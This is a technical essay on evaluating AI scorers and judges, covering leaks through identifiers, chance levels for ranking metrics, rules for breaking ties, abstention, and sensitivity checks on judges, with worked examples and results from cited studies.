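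Removing a model's name doesn't fully hide its identity. In Chae and colleagues' study, a simple classifier matched 50.7% of selections to the correct model out of ten, although the models had written no text. But judges don't always use such clues. Without names, they showed no clear preference for their own selections once the analysis accounted for quality and each judge's strictness.

### The chance level for NDCG

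One way to look for leaks is to give a scorer only the identifiers and measure how well it ranks the candidates. With ten candidates, guessing scores 0.45 rather than zero, so a score of 0.45 is not evidence of a leak.

Suppose one of n candidates is right and the scorer ranks all of them at random. The right candidate is equally likely to land in any position, so the expected NDCG is the average of the credits for all n positions:

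expected NDCG = (1/n) × [1/log₂(2) + 1/log₂(3) + … + 1/log₂(n + 1)].

For ten candidates, the credits are 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431, 0.387, 0.356, 0.333, 0.315, 0.301 and 0.289. They add up to 4.544, so the chance level is 4.544/10 = 0.454. For five candidates it is 2.948/5 = 0.590.

The chance level also depends on how many candidates are right and how many positions earn credit. With three right candidates among ten, the expected total credit is 3 × 0.454 = 1.363 and the best possible total is 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131, so chance is 0.64. With one right candidate among ten and credit only for the top five positions, chance is 2.948/10 = 0.295. If pools vary in size, the tester should calculate the chance level for each question and average the results.

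Scores from random rankings also vary between tests. With one right candidate among ten, the standard deviation of a single question's score is about 0.21. Over 100 independent questions, the average will usually fall within about 0.04 of chance, between 0.41 and 0.50. An identifier-only score of 0.47 is therefore no sign of a leak, but 0.60 is strong evidence of one.

### Controls, and the clues they leave

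| Control | What it rules out | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random identifiers for each question | Learning that a particular name or key is usually right | Position, length, style and facts in the text |
| A new random order for each question | Learning where the right answer usually is | The judge's own preference for a slot, and any clue that moves with the candidate |
| Identifier-only input | A sizeable leak through names, keys or positions, if the score stays near chance | Clues in the content, which this test leaves out |
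| The same fields stripped from every candidate | Direct clues from ranks, scores and model names | The same information repeated in the text |

If a script numbers the candidates after the ranker has sorted them, the new identifiers reveal the ranking. The new identifier also has to replace the old name wherever it appears, including in the evidence. A trained scorer needs retraining on identifiers alone before the identifier-only test. Otherwise, it may do badly only because the input is unfamiliar. A program that breaks ties by document name can also reintroduce an identifier after the names have been replaced.

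Shuffling the candidates stops a judge's preference for one position from consistently helping the same candidate, but any single verdict can still depend on the order. For pairs, the designer can run both orders and count a win only when the same candidate wins twice. The designer can also test whether a clue affects the verdict by adding it to an answer. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attaches irrelevant sources, dates and author details to answers and checks whether the verdict changes.

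None of these controls removes clues in the content. Suppose the question is who discovered polonium, and "K7" replaces Marie Curie's name throughout the evidence. A passage about K7 winning Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry still identifies her. A judge trained on text about Curie can choose K7 even if the passage never mentions polonium.

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) measured this kind of clue with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the four options without the question and was right 38.3% of the time. Always choosing A would have scored 28.9%, and always choosing the longest option 27.8%. For 11.8% of the questions, Haiku chose the right answer in all eight random orderings of the options, so a preference for a position can't explain its score. Ovcharov attributes the score to wrong options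 that misstate the law, because a model that knows the law can recognise the option that sounds right.

To separate the effects of content and position, Ovcharov put the right answer in each of the four slots in turn. If a model chooses only by position, its accuracy in each arrangement is the share of the time it picks that slot. The four shares add up to 100%, so the average is 25%, and anything above that comes from the content. The test gave no evidence that Llama 3.1 8B was using the content. It had scored 29.2% without the questions mainly because it answered A 92% of the time.

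Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku could often answer from the options alone. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% this way, slightly below chance, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%. A question set that passes this test with one judge therefore needs retesting with each new judge.

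## Deciding what happens when candidates tie

Suppose a fixed check for the marble quiz accepts any number from 0 to 1, since the answer must be a probability. It rejects B, whose answer is 3, and gives A, C and D equal scores. The system still has to return one answer, so something other than the check has to choose it. If the program takes the first accepted candidate in the model's own order (A, D, C, B), it returns A, and the model's ranking determines the result. If it takes the answer to which the generator assigned the highest probability, the generator's ranking determines the result. If a trained judge picks, the result depends on the judge's training labels, even though the verifier is a fixed rule.

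### Why ties are common

A pass-or-fail check gives only two scores, so any pool of three or more candidates must contain a tie. Running more checks helps only if they separate right candidates from wrong ones. *R2E-Gym* (2025), which describes a system for training models to repair software, found that typically fewer than 20% of the tests written by its testing agents could do this. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) lists the same problem among the weaknesses of checking code by running it.

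Judges that give whole-number scores also produce ties. With ten candidates and a scale from 1 to 5, at least two candidates must get the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) makes the scores finer by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If a judge puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5, the candidate gets 4.4. This makes exact ties rare, but the differences can be too small to mean much. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) found that many of these scores and the gaps between the top two candidates were tightly clustered.

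Search engines also produce ties. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, examined the ranked lists that teams submitted to TREC's web-search tasks between 2009 and 2014. On average, 77% of the submissions contained ties, and 26% of the documents were tied, in groups of about 12.

### Five tie rules

In the most extreme case, a scorer gives ten candidates the same score and only one is right. The scores don't help identify the right candidate, but the scorer's measured performance can be anything from poor to perfect, depending on how the tie is broken. A common measure is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first right candidate.

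| Rule | What happens to the tied candidates | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The right candidate goes first | 1.0 |
| Unfavourable | The right candidate goes last | 0.1 |
| Random | The software shuffles them | Between 0.1 and 1.0 |
| Average over orders | The evaluator averages the score over every possible order | 0.293 |
| Abstention | The scorer declines to choose | None |

The average works like the chance level for NDCG, with reciprocal ranks in place of credits:

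(1/10) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) = 2.929/10 = 0.293.

Placing all ten candidates at the middle position, 5.5, would give a lower figure, 1/5.5 = 0.18. For NDCG, the favourable rule gives 1, the unfavourable rule gives 0.289, and the average is 0.454, the chance level.

The favourable and unfavourable rules can only be used in an evaluation, because applying them requires knowing which candidate is right. A working system has to choose at random, abstain or use a fixed order, such as the order in which candidates appear in a file. A fixed order can have the same effect as the favourable rule if the right candidates happen to come first.

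Random shuffling is fair, but it adds noise. Over 100 independent questions like this one, the mean reciprocal rank would usually be within about 0.05 of 0.293. Averaging over every possible order removes the noise, but ten tied candidates have 3,628,800 orders, and larger groups have far too many to list.

McSherry and Najork (2008), in *Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores*, derived formulas for the exact average of six measures over all possible orders of the tied candidates, without listing those orders. For NDCG, every position in a tied group gets the group's average credit for relevance. For reciprocal rank, the formula uses the probability that the first correct candidate lands in each position. If four candidates tie for first place and two are correct, the first correct one is in position 1 in half of the orders, position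 2 in a third and position 3 in a sixth. The expected reciprocal rank is 1/2 + (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/6 × 1/3) ≈ 0.72. In their tests, the extra computing time was negligible for most measures and about 25% for reciprocal rank.

### Knowledge graph models that tied with the right answer

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). To test whether a model can fill in missing facts, researchers hide one entity in a triple and have the model score every entity in the graph as a replacement. They then report the mean reciprocal rank of the right entity.

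Several neural networks had shown large gains on FB15k-237, a standard test set, that didn't carry over to other data. ConvKB, for example, scored 21.8% higher than an older model, ConvE, on FB15k-237 but 42.3% lower on another set. In *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that some of these models often gave wrong candidates exactly the same score as the right one. In one example, 8,520 of the 14,541 wrong candidates tied with the right one. The average number of ties was 125 for ConvKB and 197 for a similar model, CapsE, compared with 0.002 for ConvE.

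The ties came from a step inside the networks that turns negative values into zero. In ConvKB and CapsE, this step zeroed about 90% of the values for correct triples, so the rest of the network received nearly the same input for many different triples. The evaluation code put the correct triple at the start of the list before sorting, and the sort left tied items in their existing order, so the correct triple ranked above every triple it tied with. Under this procedure, a model that gave every triple the same score would get a perfect result.

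Sun and colleagues rescored the models with the right triple first, last and in a random place among the candidates:

| Model | Published score | Right triple first | Random place | Right triple last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |
| KBAT | 0.518 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

CapsE beats RotatE by 0.175 with the favourable rule but trails it by 0.186 with random placement. KBAT's score also fell sharply, but that was because Sun and colleagues fixed its original code, which had leaked test data into the model. After the fix, the tie rule made no difference to KBAT's score.

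The mean rank provides a check on these figures, because moving the right triple from first to last among its ties should worsen its rank by the number of wrong candidates tied with it. CapsE's mean rank went from 305 to 502, and the difference of 197 equals the average number of ties that Sun and colleagues counted.

They recommend placing tied candidates in random order. The favourable rule rewards a model for failing to distinguish candidates, and they consider the unfavourable rule too harsh because it always assumes the worst. They also argue that a user faced with equal scores can only pick at random. The user could also abstain, but random placement is still a sensible default for an evaluation that requires a complete ranking. Five runs with different random seeds gave almost identical scores because the test set is large.

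At least some later work adopted the rule. *MLMLM* (2020), which introduces another model for this task, used random placement in all its evaluations and compared its model only with methods tested in a similar way, although the model's own scores didn't have the problem.

### Search results ranked by document name

The standard program for scoring TREC submissions, trec_eval, sorts each list by score before evaluating it and breaks ties by document name. Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues described the resulting bias in 2010. *Tie-breaking Bias in IR*, a web page from their institute, IRIT, illustrates the bias with two imaginary researchers.

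Alice's and Bob's systems each return a wrong document and a right one with tied scores of 0.8, followed by a wrong one with 0.5. trec_eval breaks the ties by document name. It puts Alice's right document, WSJ5, first, while Bob's, AP8, stays second, so Alice's evaluation score is twice his. Bob then changes his system, which now finds a right document called WSJ4 instead of AP8. His evaluation score rises, although the new system is no better than the old one.

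How much tie order matters depends on the scorer. McSherry and Najork tested scoring functions that produce many ties, such as the number of links to a web page, and found that the order of tied items could change which function came out ahead. Lin and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking*, found much smaller effects with ordinary search formulas. They used the search engine Lucene, which breaks ties by an internal number that depends on when it added each document. Because Lucene adds many documents in parallel, these numbers change whenever someone rebuilds the index.

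Lin and Yang built five indexes for each of seven test collections. The scores usually differed in the fourth decimal place and sometimes in the third, with a largest difference of 0.0058. These differences are much smaller than in the knowledge graph case, partly because these search formulas produce fewer ties and partly because their arbitrary orders sometimes helped the right document and sometimes hurt it, while the knowledge graph code always helped the right answer. But Lin and Yang point out that successive records on some leaderboards also differ only in the third decimal place.

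Lin and Yang broke ties by the documents' permanent names, so that repeated runs give the same result. This made simple queries about 20% slower and one kind of expanded query on tweets 90% slower. It also doesn't remove the bias that Cabanac and colleagues described, because a document can still rank higher because of its name. For tweets, Lin and Yang put the newest first instead, which makes more sense because people searching tweets often want recent ones. If a designer thinks recency matters, it belongs in the ranking as a stated preference.

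McSherry and Najork published formulas that average over the possible orders of tied candidates, which would have avoided the problem. Ten years later, Lin and Yang wrote that these formulas "have not gained traction".

### Ties created by rounding

More recently, ties have arisen because many models now run with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones to save computing power. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so a program has to round any score between the two to one or the other. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports a query for which five candidates tied at 1 and the next 19 tied at 0.996.

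The table gives the NDCG for the top ten results of two rerankers, models that reorder search results.

| Method | Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | gte-multilingual-reranker-base |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit throughout | 0.735 | 0.741 |
| 16-bit, ties left in file order | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| 16-bit, averaged over orders | 0.684 | 0.742 |
| 16-bit with the last step in 32-bit, averaged over orders | 0.734 | 0.743 |

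When ties are left in file order, the Qwen model appears to improve at lower numerical precision and overtakes the other model. Yang and colleagues think this happens because right answers tended to come earlier in the data. In a second dataset, AskUbuntu, the evaluation code put every right candidate before every wrong one, so leaving ties in file order had the same effect as the favourable rule.

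Averaging over orders corrects the ranking of the two models but makes the Qwen model look worse than it is, because rounding has erased differences that the model computed. Yang and colleagues fix this by converting the model's raw outputs to 32-bit before the final step that turns them into scores. This typically takes one line of code and needs no retraining. For the Qwen model, it cut the average gap in reciprocal rank between the best and worst orders from 0.380 to 0.012. A simple fix like this is worth looking for before choosing a tie rule.

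### Comparing rankings that contain ties

Kendall's tau, which measures how well a judge's ranking matches people's, also has to deal with ties. Let C be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, D the number they put in opposite orders, and N the total number of pairs. A pair that is tied in either ranking counts towards neither C nor D. The two common versions are

tau-a = (C − D) / N

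tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)),

where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking. Tau-a is the result to expect if someone broke the ties at random. Tau-b adjusts for the information lost to ties.

Suppose people rank four chatbots P, Q, R, S, which makes six pairs, and three judges rank them as follows:

| Judge's ranking | C | D | Tied pairs | Tau-a | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
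| P and Q tied, then R and S tied | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Q, P, R, S | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All four tied | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Undefined |

Tau-b gives a higher score to the judge that left two pairs undecided than to the one that decided every pair and got one wrong. The evaluator may want this, but it also means that a coarse scale can raise a judge's tau-b. Corsi and Urbano explain that tau-a is meant for measuring accuracy against a reference ranking, and tau-b for measuring agreement between two rankings when neither is the reference. If the human ranking is the standard, tau-a is the better choice.

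Breaking ties by name before comparing two rankings makes the rankings look more alike than they are, because the tied items then appear in the same order in both. Corsi and Urbano showed this with rank-biased overlap, a similarity measure that gives more weight to the top of a ranking.

### Minimum margins and abstention

A scorer can also treat near-ties as ties. With a minimum margin of 0.05, it chooses the top candidate only if that candidate leads the runner-up by at least 0.05, and otherwise abstains. The margin should be larger than the differences between the scorer's repeated scores for the same candidate. As with any fixed rule, the designer should set it before seeing the test results. When scores are as tightly clustered as those in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, even a small margin may make the scorer abstain often.

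Abstention usually raises accuracy on the questions a scorer still decides, which can be misleading. Suppose a scorer picks the right candidate for 70 of 100 questions when it must always choose. If it abstains whenever the top candidates' scores fall within a set margin, it decides 60 questions and gets 51 right. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, but it picks the right candidate for 19 fewer questions.

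| | Always chooses | Abstains on near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Questions decided | 100 | 60 |
| Right | 70 | 51 |
| Wrong | 30 | 9 |
| Accuracy on decided questions | 70% | 85% |
| Right answers out of all questions | 70% | 51% |

The margin prevented 21 wrong choices but also 19 right ones. That is worthwhile if a person can handle the 40 undecided questions, or if a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer, but not if users need an answer every time. The 85% accuracy counts only the questions the scorer decided, and a scorer could get 100% by deciding only the five easiest. Someone who sees only the 85% can't tell that 40% of the questions were left undecided, or whether the margin was worthwhile.

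An evaluator can compare two systems that abstain by adjusting their margins until both decide the same share of questions, or by reporting accuracy at several margins. Accuracies of 85% on 60 questions and 80% on 90 are hard to compare, because the second system may have attempted harder questions.

### Two designs from 2026

Ties also matter when developers train a verifier. Several of the sampled solutions to a maths problem may be right, and there is no reason to prefer one to another. The verifier in *HSRM*, a small model that reads the generator's internal activations instead of its text, learns from pairs that contain one right and one wrong solution. If the right one scores s₁ and the wrong one s₂, the penalty is

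log(1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

The penalty is 0.13 when the right solution scores 2 points higher than the wrong one, 0.69 when their scores are equal, and 2.13 when the right solution scores 2 points lower. Training averages the penalty over every pair of right and wrong solutions to a problem. Two right solutions are never paired, so the penalty doesn't favor scoring one above the other. Training skips problems whose solutions are all right or all wrong, because they provide no pairs.

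The paper compares this with two other training methods. ListMLE learns a complete order, so it has to put correct solutions in an arbitrary sequence. Binary cross-entropy scores each solution separately. The figures are the percentage of problems for which the verifier picked a correct solution out of eight, with the standard deviation across training runs.

| Training method | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 (competition maths) |
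|---|---|---|
| Pairs of right and wrong solutions | 85.9 ± 0.6 | 66.9 ± 0.9 |
| ListMLE | 84.6 ± 1.4 | 66.7 ± 1.4 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 83.9 ± 0.5 | 66.6 ± 2.2 |

The advantage on GSM8K is modest, and the differences on MATH-500 are too small to count as evidence. The method is still a sensible choice because it doesn't train the verifier to rank solutions in an order nobody intended. The trained verifier will still usually give two right solutions slightly different scores, and the higher-scoring one is selected. In best-of-N this is harmless unless the selected solution reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

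*LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) handles ties between finished candidates. A language model scores each candidate on hard criteria, which are requirements such as working code. The system multiplies each candidate's scores together, then has the model compare the top two candidates directly, in both orders. The model can answer "tie" or "unknown", and it must cite evidence from both candidates to prefer one.

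Soft criteria, which the model writes for each problem, count only if the two hard scores differ by at most 0.01. A candidate that is clearly worse on the requirements therefore can't win on softer qualities. But when scores are products, a fixed margin can treat a small relative difference as large and a large one as small. Scores of 0.900 and 0.880 are far enough apart to exclude the soft criteria, while 0.020 and 0.012 count as close, although the first is two-thirds higher than the second. A margin based on the ratio of the scores would avoid this problem.

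If no candidate reaches a hard score of 0.5, or at least three judgements on hard criteria are unknown, the system writes up to three new candidates and chooses again instead of abstaining. Across two models and eight benchmarks, the full system was more accurate than selection with *LLM-as-a-Verifier* in nine of the 16 combinations, equal in four and worse in three. The experiment changed the selection method and added new candidates at the same time, so it doesn't show how much the tie rule contributed.

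### What to publish

An evaluation should state its tie rule precisely enough for someone else to apply it. "Sorted by score" isn't enough, because it leaves the order of tied candidates up to the software. If a trained model breaks the ties, the evaluator should name the model and report how often it made the choice.

The most useful measure of ties is the share of questions on which a right candidate ties with a wrong one, because ties among only right or only wrong candidates don't affect the reciprocal rank. The size of the tied groups also matters, since a tie between two candidates can change the reciprocal rank much less than a tie among 8,521.

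Evaluators should report the average score over all orders of the tied candidates, or the score under the random rule if no formula is available, alongside the scores under the favourable and unfavourable rules. For CapsE, the main result would have been 0.150, with a range from 0.134 to 0.511, instead of the published 0.523. If the ranges of two systems don't overlap, no tie rule can change which is better on that test. When the ranges overlap, the evaluator should check whether the tie rule changes which system ranks higher before naming a winner. If a system abstains, the evaluator should also report how often it did so and how many of all the questions it answered correctly.

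## Testing whether the result survives changes to the scorer

A fixed rule gives repeatable scores, but people choose its weights, thresholds and way of reading answers, and a bad choice produces the same mistake every time. Verma scored Qwen3-14B in four ways on one sample of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Three methods gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth gave 21.1%, about what guessing would give, because it looked for the answer letter in a place that didn't suit the prompt's chat format. Comparing the four methods revealed this problem, which rerunning the fourth would not have done.

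A sensitivity check changes the scorer to see whether the conclusion holds. Fuzzing looks for outright bugs, while a sensitivity check also covers choices that are reasonable but could have gone another way. It makes sense to start with the cheapest changes:

1. Vary the weights and thresholds on the same saved outputs.
2. Remove one component of the score at a time.
3. Replace the scorer with one that works differently.
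4. Corrupt the evidence and see whether the score falls.
5. Compare the scores with the judgement of people who can't see them.

The first two usually need only arithmetic. As with the rule itself, the tester should choose the alternatives before seeing any results.

### Finding the weight at which the order changes

Suppose an evaluator compares two systems that answer questions from documents. Coverage measures how much of the question an answer addresses, and traceability measures how much of the answer a reader can trace to a source.

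| System | Coverage | Traceability | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.660 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.690 |

If w is the weight on coverage, A scores 0.90w + 0.50(1 − w) and B scores 0.60w + 0.75(1 − w). The scores are equal when 0.55w = 0.25, which gives w ≈ 0.455. A scores higher than B only when w is above that value.

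Reporting the weight at which the two systems change order is more useful than reporting a range of scores. Anyone who would give traceability a weight of 0.55 or more should prefer B. The ranges don't show this. As the coverage weight goes from 0.4 to 0.6, A scores between 0.66 and 0.74 and B between 0.66 and 0.69. These ranges overlap, but if two systems' scores rise and fall together, their ranges can overlap even when one system scores higher at every weight.

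The crossing also depends on how the evaluator scales each component. If a stricter traceability check halved both systems' traceability scores, the crossing would move to a coverage weight of 0.29, and A would win with weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

*StoreBench* (2026) tests models at running a simulated online shop, and the order of two models in its ranking depends on how the score is weighted. The published score gives a weight of 0.7 to business results, 0.2 to reliability and 0.1 to continuity, and Gemini 3.8 Flash beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.552 to 0.538. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, Sol leads by 0.619 to 0.608. The scores change linearly between these two settings, so the models swap places when the reliability weight reaches about 0.31. The top four models keep their places throughout, so their order is much better supported than Flash's lead over Sol.

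A score with three or more components has no single crossing weight. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2018) calls a ranking stable if small changes to the weights don't alter it, and lets the user define a range of acceptable weights. It also suggests that publishers may want to choose weights that give a stable ranking. This is risky in an evaluation, because a designer who has seen the scores can choose weights that give a stable ranking favouring one system.

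Another option is to try many random weights. *BenchScope* (2026) did this for a leaderboard that combines several benchmarks. The leading model changed in 38% of trials when every mix of weights was equally likely, but in only 12% when the weights stayed close to equal. Readers therefore need to know how far the weights varied to interpret a figure like this.

Recalculating a ranking with new weights can also change it for reasons other than the weights. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, tested 500 random sets of weights but used a different normalisation from the one in its main ranking. Even with the published weights, the two normalisations placed four models differently, so some of the apparent sensitivity to weights came from the change in normalisation.

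*BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, weights each grading criterion 1, 3, 5 or 10 by importance. Its ranking stayed fairly stable when those weights became 1, 9, 25 and 100, and when each category of criteria in turn counted three times as much.

### Removing one component

*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) ranks models by how they adjust their register to a prompt. The same four models ranked highest under every combined score tested, including one with equal weights and one with a term removed, but the order of the top three depended on the formula. The published formula put DeepSeek-V3.2 first, while one of its components alone put Gemma-3-27B first.

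Two rankings can be highly correlated even when many models change places by a lot. When *BenchScope* removed MMLU-Pro, which largely duplicated another benchmark, the new ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.946 with the old one, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But 1,477 of the more than 4,500 models moved by over 100 places.

A robustness test can also leave out a group of questions. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether models recognise how urgently a patient needs care. Leaving out the questions from one source moved GPT-5-mini from third to eighth, although the best and worst models stayed the same.

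The order of two models is especially likely to change when their scores are close. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) kept only questions that showed little sign of favouring a particular model family. On four benchmarks, this reversed the order of 31% to 47% of the pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other. Any smaller set of questions will reverse some close pairs, so the paper also drew random subsets with a similar make-up. The reversal rates were 17 to 29 percentage points higher with the selected questions than with the random subsets.

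### Replacing the scorer

In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) used two scorers to grade twelve models' answers to 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. One matched text and numbers against a reference answer. The other was phi4-mini, a small model from a family that wasn't in the test. It judged every answer except those to yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Text and number matching | Judge |
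|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% (10th) | 94.8% (1st) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 75.1% (12th) | 92.4% (tied for 7th) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.8% (6th) | 87.2% (12th) |

Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the two scorers was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from no relationship with so few models. Pall checked whether long answers explained the disagreements and found no clear effect of length after controlling for task and model.

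Pall also tried accepting an answer if either scorer accepted it. This moved DeepSeek's model from last place to a tie for first, with 98.0%, because the judge accepted 93 of the model's 99 answers that text matching had rejected among the questions the judge marked. The judge also disputed some answers that text matching had accepted, but those objections didn't count under this rule. The systems described earlier that send only rejected answers to a judge have the same asymmetry.

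Which ranking is the right one depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If a program that needs an exact format will read the answers, the text-matching score matters. The judge is closer to measuring whether the content is right, but it makes mistakes too. It agreed with another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on only 79.9% of the 874 answers that both marked.

When the scorer is a model, the tester should first rerun it with nothing changed. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, compare two models' saved answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts under eight sets of instructions. The result for each prompt was a win, a tie or a loss for the first model.

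| Change to the judge | Change in overall score (0 to 100) | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 1 point | 21.2% |
| Instructions that put accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% |
| Verdict only, with no reasoning and fewer instructions | −4.09 | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4.1 (separate experiment) | 0.18 | 38.3% |

More than a quarter of the outcomes changed under the accuracy instructions, but Yorke estimates that the instructions account for only 6.7 percentage points of that. Most of the change was ordinary variation between runs, as the first row shows. The overall score moves little because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. Even small movements can matter on a crowded leaderboard, where three identical runs placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

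Ayyagari tested 15 predictions that one model would beat another. Twelve held in every repeat run of the main judge, but only eight held with every judge that evaluated them. *OSCAR* (2026) found that correcting judges' verdicts for position, length and favouritism towards models from their own family changed which model topped a leaderboard.

Changing a judge's prompt doesn't always matter this much. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), three grading prompts for research-level mathematics produced nearly the same rankings of solutions, with correlations above 0.9. The experiment averaged 64 judge calls for each solution, which removes much of the variation that Yorke measured.

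### Choosing a verifier with the wrong mistakes

The results of a verifier test also depend on which wrong answers it includes. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* used 400 videos, each with one true statement and two false ones. In one video, some jars are partly hidden when a phone first appears. One false statement is that the phone never appears (an event denial), and the other is that the jars are fully visible at that moment (a wrong detail).

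The study tested four models, each with and without written reasoning, for a total of eight possible verifiers. It chose the best verifier using part of the videos, then measured how well that verifier caught wrong details in the rest. When it chose by accuracy on event denials, it always selected InternVL3.5-38B without reasoning, which scored 54.1% on wrong details, where guessing would score 50%. When it chose by accuracy on wrong details, it always selected Qwen3-VL-32B, usually without reasoning, and the score was 63.0%. Choosing by event denials therefore lowered accuracy on wrong details by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 15.3.

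InternVL's accuracy at rejecting event denials was 86.5% with the video and 74.6% without it, so it hardly needed the video. Qwen's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 8.3% without the video.

The choice also affected the best-of-five selection described earlier. The generator's first answer was right 44.0% of the time. InternVL raised this to about 48% and Qwen to about 53%. People labelled 100 of the generator's wrong answers by hand. Of these, 73 got a detail wrong and only three denied the event, so wrong details were the better test for this use.

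The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The drop appeared in all 21 ways of splitting the videos, but on one split fixed separately in advance it was 4.8 points and not statistically significant. Among the four verifiers that wrote out their reasoning, it was 4.5 points and also not significant.

### Corrupting the evidence

The earlier swapping test exchanged evidence between candidates to see whether the scores changed accordingly. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to reference answers, replacing each one with a wrong name or term and telling the judge to mark answers against it. For a question about a goalkeeper, they replaced "Gianluigi Buffon" with "Joyce John II", who isn't a footballer. A judge that follows the reference should accept "Joyce John II" and reject "Buffon".

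| Judge | General questions, original reference | General questions, swapped | Science questions, original reference | Science questions, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% | 64.2% | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Llama's accuracy with the original references was high partly because it had already learned the answers in training. When the swapped reference matched the answer a judge would have given on its own, the gap in accuracy between original and swapped references almost disappeared. A judge that ignores absurd references will also mark up-to-date answers wrong when the facts have changed since its training.

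A test can also plant the error in the sources that a system reads. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) altered source passages, for example by changing a 48% rise in attendance to 35%, and had three models answer questions from the altered text. The same three models then judged the answers against the original passages, without being told what had changed. They caught 84.6% of the answers that gave only the false value, but only 66.7% of those that gave both the true and the false value.

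### Comparing with blinded human judgement

All the scorers can make the same mistake, so people should do the last check. They should see the outputs in random order, without the scores or the systems' names. In the video study, two annotators separately judged all 1,200 statements against the full videos, with the three statements for each video shuffled and no model output shown. They agreed on 98.2% of the statements. On only the videos whose statements both annotators had confirmed, choosing the wrong verifier still lost between 9.2 and 10.7 points.

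Human review can also show that a judge was right when it appeared to be wrong. The judges in Selvam and Ghosh's experiment sometimes flagged answers that had avoided the planted error, which looked like false alarms. Reviewers examined 25 of these flags and found no genuine false alarms. In each case, the answer contained another error, its label was wrong, or the case was unclear. The reviewers chose these cases to explain the pattern, so their finding isn't an estimate of how often false alarms occur.

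### Varying the assumptions about a judge

In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked when a judge's scores are enough to rank systems without labels. If the judge only marks answers right or wrong, the earlier formula for measured accuracy applies, so the better system scores higher as long as the judge's two error rates are the same for every system and add up to less than 1. The rates themselves don't need to be known.

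This no longer holds with three or more score levels. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers from each of two systems, K and L, as 1 (wrong), 2 (partly right) or 3 (right).

| | Number of 1s | Number of 2s | Number of 3s | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, if the judge is accurate | 25 | 60 | 15 | 1.90 |
| L, if the judge is accurate | 45 | 15 | 40 | 1.95 |
| K, if the judge gives a quarter of partly right answers a 1 | 5 | 80 | 15 | 2.10 |
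| L, if the judge gives a quarter of partly right answers a 1 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 2.00 |

The judge gives the same marks in both cases, but L is better in the first and K in the second. Having the same judge mark more questions wouldn't show which is better. The evaluator needs outside information about how the judge treats partly right answers.

Vossler and colleagues handle this with Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of assumptions about the judge, favours those that fit the scores, and produces a range of plausible ranks for each system. They then varied their assumptions about how consistently the judges treated different systems and how good the judges were likely to be. Rankings were stable on four of five datasets, but not on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems with three score levels. Changing the assumptions about the judges' quality made little difference.

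The next table shows how often the 95% intervals contained a system's true rank. The intervals in the bootstrap column were computed as if the judges' scores were correct, so they reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

| Dataset | Bootstrap | Bayesian, consistent judges | Bayesian, judges may vary between systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 72% | 85% | 85% |
| MMLU Pro | 90% | 93% | 94% |
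| TLDR | 73% | 92% | 92% |
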